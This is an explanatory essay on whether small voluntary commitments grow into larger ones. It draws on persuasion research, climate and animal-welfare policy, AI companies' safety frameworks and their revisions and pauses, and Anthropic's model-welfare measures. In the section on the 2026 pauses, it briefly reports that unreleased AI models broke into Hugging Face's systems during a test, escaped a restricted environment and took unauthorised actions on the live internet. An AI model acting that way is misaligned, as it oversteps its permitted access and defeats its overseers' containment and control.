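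*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has obtained as large an effect since the original experiment. It also describes a 2003 replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If about half of all participants agree to the large request, this means that roughly 58 percent agree after receiving the small request and 42 percent agree without it. The technique also worked only when the request served a good cause.

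The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful. If so, a more demanding first favour should have a larger effect, because people would learn more about themselves from it. Dillard and colleagues found no such pattern, which is mildly encouraging for anyone proposing a small first step. But the effect depended on whether people received an incentive for the first favour, and a company that makes a pledge usually receives good publicity, which may act as an incentive.

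Timing can matter too. In an experiment reported in *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), a small request generally made people more likely to accept a larger one, except when the same person made the second request immediately after the first. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) lists several processes that could affect the result, including reactance, in which people resist because they feel pushed.

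### Policies that create their own supporters

A government has no self-image to change in this way, so political scientists explain footholds by looking at who gains from the first policy and will defend the next one.

Germany's support for renewable electricity shows how a small first step can lead to a larger one. A 1991 law made utilities buy renewable power at a guaranteed price, which cost them little while the country had few wind turbines. When the government proposed cutting the payments in 1997, the wind industry protested alongside farmers and metalworkers, and the scheme survived. In 2000 a new law guaranteed prices for 20 years. The political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that governments could build support for a carbon price this way, by first helping clean-energy industries grow. Many governments did adopt the policies in that order, though those that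 cared about the climate might have adopted a carbon price anyway.

Another approach is to start with a low carbon tax and raise it. *Behavioural Economics and Public Support for Carbon Pricing* discusses the advantages and drawbacks of such gradual increases. British Columbia introduced a tax of 10 Canadian dollars a tonne in 2008 and raised it on a legislated schedule to 30 dollars in 2012. The tax stayed there until 2018, rose to 80 dollars by 2024, and ended for consumers in April 2025.

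British Columbia's carbon tax started at a low rate that led to higher ones, but the low start didn't give the tax enough defenders to survive. The province had returned much of the early revenue through cuts to other taxes, which people could easily enjoy without connecting them to the carbon tax. German wind farm owners, by contrast, knew exactly which law their payments came from.

### Do good deeds excuse bad ones?

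Moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel freer to act badly afterward, would make a small commitment counterproductive. In the best-known study, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave participants a chance to reject blatantly prejudiced statements. Those participants were then more likely than others to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision. The effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but when many laboratories repeated the study together, they found an effect of 0.15.

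*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes three other prominent results that later researchers failed to reproduce. In one of the replications, people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity, although the theory predicted they would give less.

Two earlier reviews estimated the average licensing effect at about 0.3 standard deviations. But they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing, so they left out foot-in-the-door experiments, which mostly show the opposite effect. Kuper and Bott reanalysed the reviews' data in 2019 to allow for journals' preference for positive results, and concluded that the true average was much smaller and might be zero.

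Ferguson and colleagues then pooled 217 results from about 31,000 participants, including studies that the earlier reviews had left out. They found reliable licensing, of 0.25 standard deviations, where researchers measured bad behaviour such as cheating, but not where they measured whether people did less good. In foot-in-the-door studies with requests for a good cause, a first good deed made a second more likely, by 0.44 standard deviations.

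Nobody has shown that the same is true of companies, but if it is, a company that makes a pledge is more likely to use it to excuse misconduct elsewhere than to refuse the next pledge. A 2013 field study by Verena Tiefenbeck and colleagues found something similar in households. Residents who received a water-saving campaign used less water but more electricity.

### A nudge in place of a tax

A small measure can also displace a larger one without making anyone feel virtuous. Some economists worried that "nudges", which steer people's choices without restricting them, would weaken support for taxes and regulation. In 2017 Richard Thaler, who helped popularise nudges, remarked that the only reference given for this view was an opinion piece by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann and Emily Ho read the piece, were puzzled by the lack of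 evidence, and designed an experiment with Loewenstein.

In six studies published in 2019, participants imagined that they were policymakers considering a carbon tax of 40 dollars a ton. Some could also choose a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. These participants could adopt both policies. In the first study, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only option, compared with 55 percent when the nudge was also available.

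| Comparison | Support for the tax alone, or before the nudge | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | 70% | 55% |
| **Larger repeat** | 72% | 63% |
| **Larger repeat, stressing the tax's cost to consumers** | 46% | 38% |
| **Costly tax and green energy nudge** | 45% | 26% |
| **Costly tax and pension nudge** | 44% | 44% |
| **Questions in a different order** | 61% | 43% |

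The two drops in the larger repeat were small enough to be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing. A nudge about pensions had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so participants weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge either. The researchers also tested 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was about 17 points lower among graduates who considered the nudge first.

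Participants generally rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, or more so, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The researchers suspected that people wanted to believe in a painless solution. In the last study, 70 percent supported the tax when they considered it first, and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. But support rose to 72 percent when the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources, and to 73 percent when they instead explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80 percent with either explanation.

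This suggests an inexpensive remedy, which is to publish an honest estimate of a measure's effect when announcing it. A company has little reason to advertise how small its pledge's effect will be, so regulators or campaigners would probably have to publish the estimate.

However, participants in these studies made hypothetical decisions about both policies within a few minutes, so the results can't show what people would support after living with the nudge for five years. By then, the nudge might have failed visibly or made stronger action seem normal.

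### Promises that head off laws

Companies can also take a small step to avoid a larger one, as American electricity companies hoped to do with their climate pledges in 1995. Writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra explained that a firm may do more than the law requires to persuade people that stricter rules are unnecessary. One of his examples was the stock market's circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply and might help the industry avoid a tax.

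Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher regulation, even the activists, who might have been expected to see through them. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

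That last finding is awkward for campaigners, who usually want as many companies as possible to sign. An industry-wide pledge probably does more good while it lasts, but it also seems to weaken demand for a law the most. If the pledge then collapses, as the banks' climate alliance did, the public could be left with neither a pledge nor a law.

Replacing a law with a voluntary scheme is not always a loss. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can be cheaper to arrange, provided companies follow through. In Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and activists benefit. An active regulator also gives companies a reason to act early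 enough to forestall its rules.

### Complacency or momentum on animal welfare?

Animal advocates have long had a version of this argument, because some want to end animal farming altogether. The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that welfare reforms reassure people that farmers treat animals well, and so make it easier to keep using animals. American death penalty law may be a parallel. Carol and Jordan Steiker suggested in 1995 that rules meant to restrain executions had encouraged death sentences by easing jurors' anxiety and sense of responsibility.

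*The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (2022) tested Francione's worry on 1,520 Americans. Each read an article about companies' cage-free egg pledges, hens in battery cages, or traffic jams. Those who read about the pledges were no less opposed to animal farming than those who read about traffic. They were also less likely to believe that farmed animals are treated well, the opposite of what Francione feared.

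Reading about the pledges may even have made people slightly more supportive of further reforms, such as better conditions for pigs. Their support was only 0.15 standard deviations higher than that of people who read the traffic article. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test. The article about battery cages had a similar effect, at 0.19, so news of a reform may have raised support mostly by reminding people how hens live.

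Shoppers' behaviour provides similar evidence. Jayson Lusk found in 2010 that publicity about a California ballot measure on cages probably led people in San Francisco and Oakland to buy more cage-free and organic eggs and fewer other eggs. But buying different eggs is much easier than supporting a ban on factory farming, so this is weak evidence about larger reforms.

Governments may also respond to the pledges. Some campaigners say that the European Commission and several American states have cited companies' progress on cage-free eggs as a reason to legislate. Faunalytics' *50 years After Singer’s Animal Liberation* summarises a more pessimistic argument that state regulation has done little to reduce animal suffering, because companies often avoid new rules or governments don't fully implement them. If that is right, one reform could lead to another without helping many animals.

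### From individuals to institutions

Most of the experiments measured what one person did or said soon after an earlier choice. In an institution, the people who face the second decision may not have made the first, so any feeling of consistency or entitlement it produced could be gone. The staff who run the first commitment are more likely to remain, and they have a professional reason to want it extended, as Europe's data protection authorities did.

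Money and parliamentary time spent on a small measure are unavailable for a larger one. Better information would not remove this kind of substitution, because it occurs even when everyone involved knows how small the first measure is. Participants in an online study do not face this constraint because they can support both a nudge and a tax without giving anything up.

The same commitment can delay stricter rules at first and later become a basis for them, but an experiment that ends after ten minutes could detect only the delay. Voluntary oversight of American animal laboratories and Europe's data protection treaty both gave officials a reason to put off stricter rules, and lawmakers later built on both. AI companies' safety frameworks have also served as a model for laws in some American states.

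A company that has paid to meet a standard can also come to support stricter rules, because it gains if its rivals have to pay too. In 2011 the main trade group for American egg producers joined the Humane Society of the United States in asking Congress for a national standard that would nearly double the space for each caged hen. The producers wanted one rule in place of conflicting state laws. The bill never passed. Pork and beef groups opposed it, partly because they feared Congress would regulate their animals next.

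## What has happened to AI companies' safety commitments so far?

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and the safeguards they will then apply. Anthropic published the first in 2023, with a promise to stop training if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI loosened its own framework in 2025, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. Both companies still paused some of their work in the second half of 2026.

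### An if-then promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its models did little more than chat. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

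Anthropic originally said, in wording quoted by PC Gamer, that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. This put almost no burden on the company in 2023, just as the 14-day limit put almost none on embryo researchers when it was new.

Anthropic has revised the policy seven times.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
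|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | September 2023 | First thresholds and safeguards, with the promise to pause |
| **2.0** | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three, and a wider escape clause |
| **2.1** | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| **2.2** | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
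| **3.0** | February 2026 | Promise to pause removed, public roadmap and risk reports added |
| **3.1** | April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| **3.2** | April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| **3.3** | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The early revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. Anthropic's public log of changes (2026) lists four ways the company fell short in the policy's first year. For instance, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Few companies publish a list like this. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests by doubling the time allowed, and concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility". It argued that rushed tests are worse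 tests, which is reasonable, but a company that simply found the schedule inconvenient could make the same argument.

The policy's if-then promise first applied in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept the promise by applying the ASL-3 safeguards, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Eight days earlier, however, it had slightly reduced what the promise required with version 2.2 of the policy, which no longer required it to defend the model's weights against sophisticated insiders.

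### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic removed the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. One reason it gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

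Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

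According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and said it would try to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost about the same. Stronger protection against theft by foreign governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

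Anthropic repealed this commitment openly and explained why at length in public, but it is harder to call the change learning. The company did discover that its tests were less informative than it had expected, but difficulty in measuring a danger is a weaker reason to relax than evidence that the danger is small. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped the firm commitment to more demanding ones.

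Anthropic dropped one commitment when it may have been close to having to fulfil it. On 10 February, the company said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, defined as doing all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed this obligation and raised the threshold to the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic now includes much of the same material in its risk reports.

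### Was it ever binding?

Anthropic's old policy always had an exception, which was in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

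Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm. The company had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In October 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, presented such policies as a practical way to get AI companies to pause. Williams and Freund agree that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the old commitments "implied".

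Both accounts can be true, but the critics have the stronger argument about trust. A company earns its reputation from the main promise in a policy, and few people read the qualifications. Anthropic got credit for a strict promise, even though its policy left it as much freedom as a looser promise would have.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but still came to accept the change. They thought that once Anthropic could not meet its own standards, it could pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and insist that the extra risk was small, or drop the promise and say why. They preferred the last option because it was honest. They also concede that by not pausing, Anthropic gave up a credible warning that might have pushed others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable, along with a justification for releasing the model, won't have the same effect.

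They were less troubled than some critics partly because they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

### How other companies scored

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect model weights. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

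Wang and colleagues gave a company zero when it had published no evidence of keeping a promise, which is like counting an emissions target as missed because it disappeared from a company's reports. This may be too harsh for security, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. A company that scored zero may still be well protected. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they keep their promises in a form that others can verify.

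At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises that was stronger on paper. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define the point at which a risk would be intolerable. They also said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, compared the 12 published frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally failed to set numerical limits on the risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause. Most of the 12 had therefore kept the easier part of their Seoul promise by publishing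 a framework, but were vague about the harder parts.

The researchers cautioned that they were grading documents, and that a company's internal practice could be better or worse than its public text. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, also tries to grade practice. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall mark, a C+, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people. These marks depend heavily on what the panel considers adequate. None of the three exercises had a comparison group, so they can't show whether the promises changed anything.

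### When the customer was the military

Promises about military use came under a different kind of pressure, because a rich customer wanted the very thing that companies had ruled out.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post at the time, two senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security, but did not discuss the weapons pledge. Support for the pledge had come from Google's employees, whose influence had apparently declined. In 2024 the company dismissed dozens of them for protesting against a contract with the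 Israeli government.

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers, but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. After the news site The Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI said it had wanted clearer rules that allowed some national security work. By mid-2025, the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic also worked for the Pentagon, but refused to allow two uses of its models: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, insisted that the company accept any lawful use. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, he gave it a deadline. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to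 the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the government's measures while the case continued, finding that officials had probably punished the company for its public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

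In a single week, Anthropic kept its two military limits at considerable expense and gave up its promise to pause. The military limits were specific, and anyone with access to the contract could tell whether the company had abandoned them. Keeping them lost Anthropic a customer, but it could still build the next model. The promise to pause was vaguer, and Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading companies by keeping it. Staff and the public were also paying attention to the Pentagon dispute, whereas few people outside the field had heard of the scaling policy. Any of these differences could explain the two decisions, and both come from a single company.

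### What the new laws make compulsory

While some companies weakened their frameworks, governments started to require such frameworks. Anthropic says its policy and others like it informed laws in California, New York and the EU, and Williams and Freund agree. American lawmakers had similarly made existing animal research committees compulsory.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
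|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Safety framework** | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| **Reporting serious incidents** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
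| **Duty to stop** | None | None | Company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about that risk. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and protect employees who report safety concerns.

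The law does not specify where companies must set their thresholds or require them to pause. A company may weaken its framework but must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so dropping a commitment quietly is illegal. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document to meet its legal duties. If regulators enforce only that document, the more ambitious promises in its scaling policy remain voluntary.

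New York came closer to a real limit. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version that was modeled on California's law and left out the ban.

The EU's code of practice is the only one of the three with something like a duty to stop. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the model's risks acceptable. The company writes the criteria for that judgment, although the AI Office can challenge them. The code therefore makes part of the Seoul promise enforceable but lets companies decide most of what the promise requires.

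### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had also relaxed its framework before first having to use it. The company had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 it said it would consider releasing one with "critical" risks if a rival had already released a similar model. The framework still required stronger safeguards while a critical model was in development.

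On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later it said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about two weeks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), it also put its largest training run on hold and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable models, which increased the computing they needed by about 20 percent. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

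OpenAI slowed down after its tests suggested that a model had reached a threshold the company had written down in advance. This is the best evidence so far that a framework can change what an AI company does. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. During a test, another of its unreleased models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but admitted that the break-in had made them more urgent.

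OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. The new rules could well be stricter. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical threshold, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But a company that starts rewriting a rule within two weeks of its first serious use can't expect outsiders to rely on the wording. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, which the company denies.

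Later in September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model escaped from a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This time an incident, rather than a threshold, prompted the pause.

Anthropic's written policy played a smaller part in its pauses. In June it had argued that one company stopping alone would only change who was in the lead, and that a credible slowdown needed several companies in several countries that could check on one another (Quartz, 2026). In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

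About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the decision to two incidents reported in late July. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet certain criteria before returning to its usual job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

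The larger decision came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and protect its weights. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

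### What was the written promise worth?

Anthropic promised to pause, withdrew the promise, and then paused anyway within six months of the last revision to its policy. The policy did not require the pause, though version 3.1 had made it clearer that the company could pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic evidently did not need a written promise to pause for a few weeks, and Williams and Freund were too pessimistic about whether it would ever stop anything.

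Under the old promise, however, Anthropic would have had to pause until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. In November the company chose the length of the delay itself, and it will decide whether to extend it. It could resume training in January with the work half done and not break its word. Amodei also continues to reject a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

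It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But shares in Anthropic, which had gone public earlier that month, rose by about 7 percent after the announcement. When companies set emissions targets, a fall in their share price was a sign that they would follow through. Investors may have had other reasons to buy Anthropic shares, such as rumours that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise suggests that they did not expect the delay to do the business much harm.

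Outside pressure may explain the pauses better than either company's policy does. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. A pause made under pressure may end once the pressure stops, even if it was sincere.

The frameworks probably also helped by giving OpenAI a written threshold and staff to test for it. Without these, the company might not have recognised that Astra needed special treatment, or might have argued about it for longer. Anthropic has met some of the non-binding goals that replaced its promise. In October it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months before its target date (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself,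 and meeting it didn't require holding back a model.

Amodei now wants Congress to turn some of these practices into law, including a limit on how quickly companies can use each model to build a stronger one. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help with that work. Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own. Like the egg producers who wanted a national cage standard, Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to follow the same rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" and says it only sometimes does the right thing when doing so is costly.

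Until such a law exists, embedded evaluators may be the best check on whether both companies follow their written commitments. These are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the companies could end them.

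## Are early AI welfare measures growing, freezing or fading?

Anthropic began adopting measures to protect its own models about two years after it published its safety policy, and so far they have cost much less to keep than that policy. It has introduced several since August 2025 and withdrawn none, so the number of measures is growing. But the most expensive has been keeping one old model running, and the other leading companies have mostly not adopted similar measures. Meanwhile, at least three American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, which cost them just as little.

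### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's first published principles for its model Claude, in May 2023, told the model to prefer answers that did not suggest it had feelings or preferences, according to Huxiu's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026), a Chinese commentary. In 2024 the company hired its first AI welfare researcher, Kyle Fish, who in April 2025 put the chance that Claude or another current model was conscious at roughly 15 percent. Estimates inside the company for one earlier model had ranged from 0.15 to 15 percent, according to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026), and such a wide range mostly reflects how little anyone knew.

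The first measure came in August 2025, when Anthropic let two models end conversations in its consumer chat service. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reports that, in tests, one of the models consistently avoided harmful tasks and showed "apparent distress" when users persisted with requests such as those for sexual content involving children. The models may end a chat only as a last resort or when the user asks them to, and not when someone might be in imminent danger. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

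That November, Anthropic promised to store the weights of its released models and to interview each model before retiring it. Staff record any preferences the model expresses, but Anthropic said it did "not commit to taking action" on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and for more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic provided both, but neither required much, and the company might have added the user support anyway for its customers' sake.

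The storage promise lasts only as long as the company does, yet bankruptcy is one of the likelier ways for the weights to be lost. A buyer could acquire them without taking on the promise. In Claude's constitution, a document published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic went slightly further and said it would try to preserve the weights even beyond its own lifetime, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed such a requirement in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo company, delete models it had built from users' pictures.

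In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", meaning something whose interests matter morally, and apologises for any unnecessary suffering it may have caused. Anthropic also promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that affect Claude and to give it more autonomy as trust grows. Neither promise has a deadline, so it would be hard for an outsider to show that Anthropic had broken either one.

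The newest measure, in force since 12 November 2026, is a ban in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It is the last item in a list that also forbids glorifying cruelty to animals. The ban applies to everyone who uses the models, including businesses that build products on them. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on models.

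| Measure | What Anthropic promises | What it does not promise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ending chats (August 2025)** | Some models can close a chat after persistent abuse | That the user can't start again | A few interrupted chats |
| **Keeping weights (November 2025)** | Storage for at least the company's lifetime | That anyone will run the model again | Storage and security |
| **Retirement interviews (November 2025)** | A record of the model's preferences | Acting on them | Staff time |
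| **Constitution (January 2026)** | Seeking the model's feedback and weighing its interests | Any particular result | Staff time and public criticism |
| **Claude Opus 3 (February 2026)** | Access after retirement, and essays for at least three months | The same for other models | Computing power |
| **Ban on abuse (November 2026)** | A rule against needless, sustained cruelty by users | Limits on Anthropic's own training and tests | Perhaps a few customers |

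Anthropic's ban on sustained, needless abuse of AI models adds a new measure and widens an existing one, Claude's ability to end chats. Anthropic can suspend or close the accounts of people who break the policy, but it mainly enforces it by letting Claude end the chat, according to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*. Claude can now do this in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as well as in the chat service, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). Goa notes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often its models end chats, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule restrains anyone.

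Anthropic also hasn't said what evidence would make it do more, whereas its safety policy named abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. Asked on a *New York Times* podcast what the company would do if a model gave itself a 72 percent chance of being conscious, chief executive Dario Amodei called the question "really hard" and said there was no framework for answering it. Anthropic could therefore leave its present measures unchanged for years without breaking any promise, however much the evidence changed.

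### The retirement of Claude Opus 3

On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process. The company then went beyond its promise by keeping the model available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also reports that, in its interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Staff suggested a blog, the model agreed, and Anthropic gave it one.

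Anthropic promised that the blog would publish weekly essays for at least three months, and that staff would review but not edit them. According to Huxiu, the essays continued until the end of July, about two months past the promised minimum. It is less clear that the blog fulfilled a preference of the model's, because staff proposed it and language models readily agree with suggestions. Anthropic also admits that the setting of an interview can bias a model's answers.

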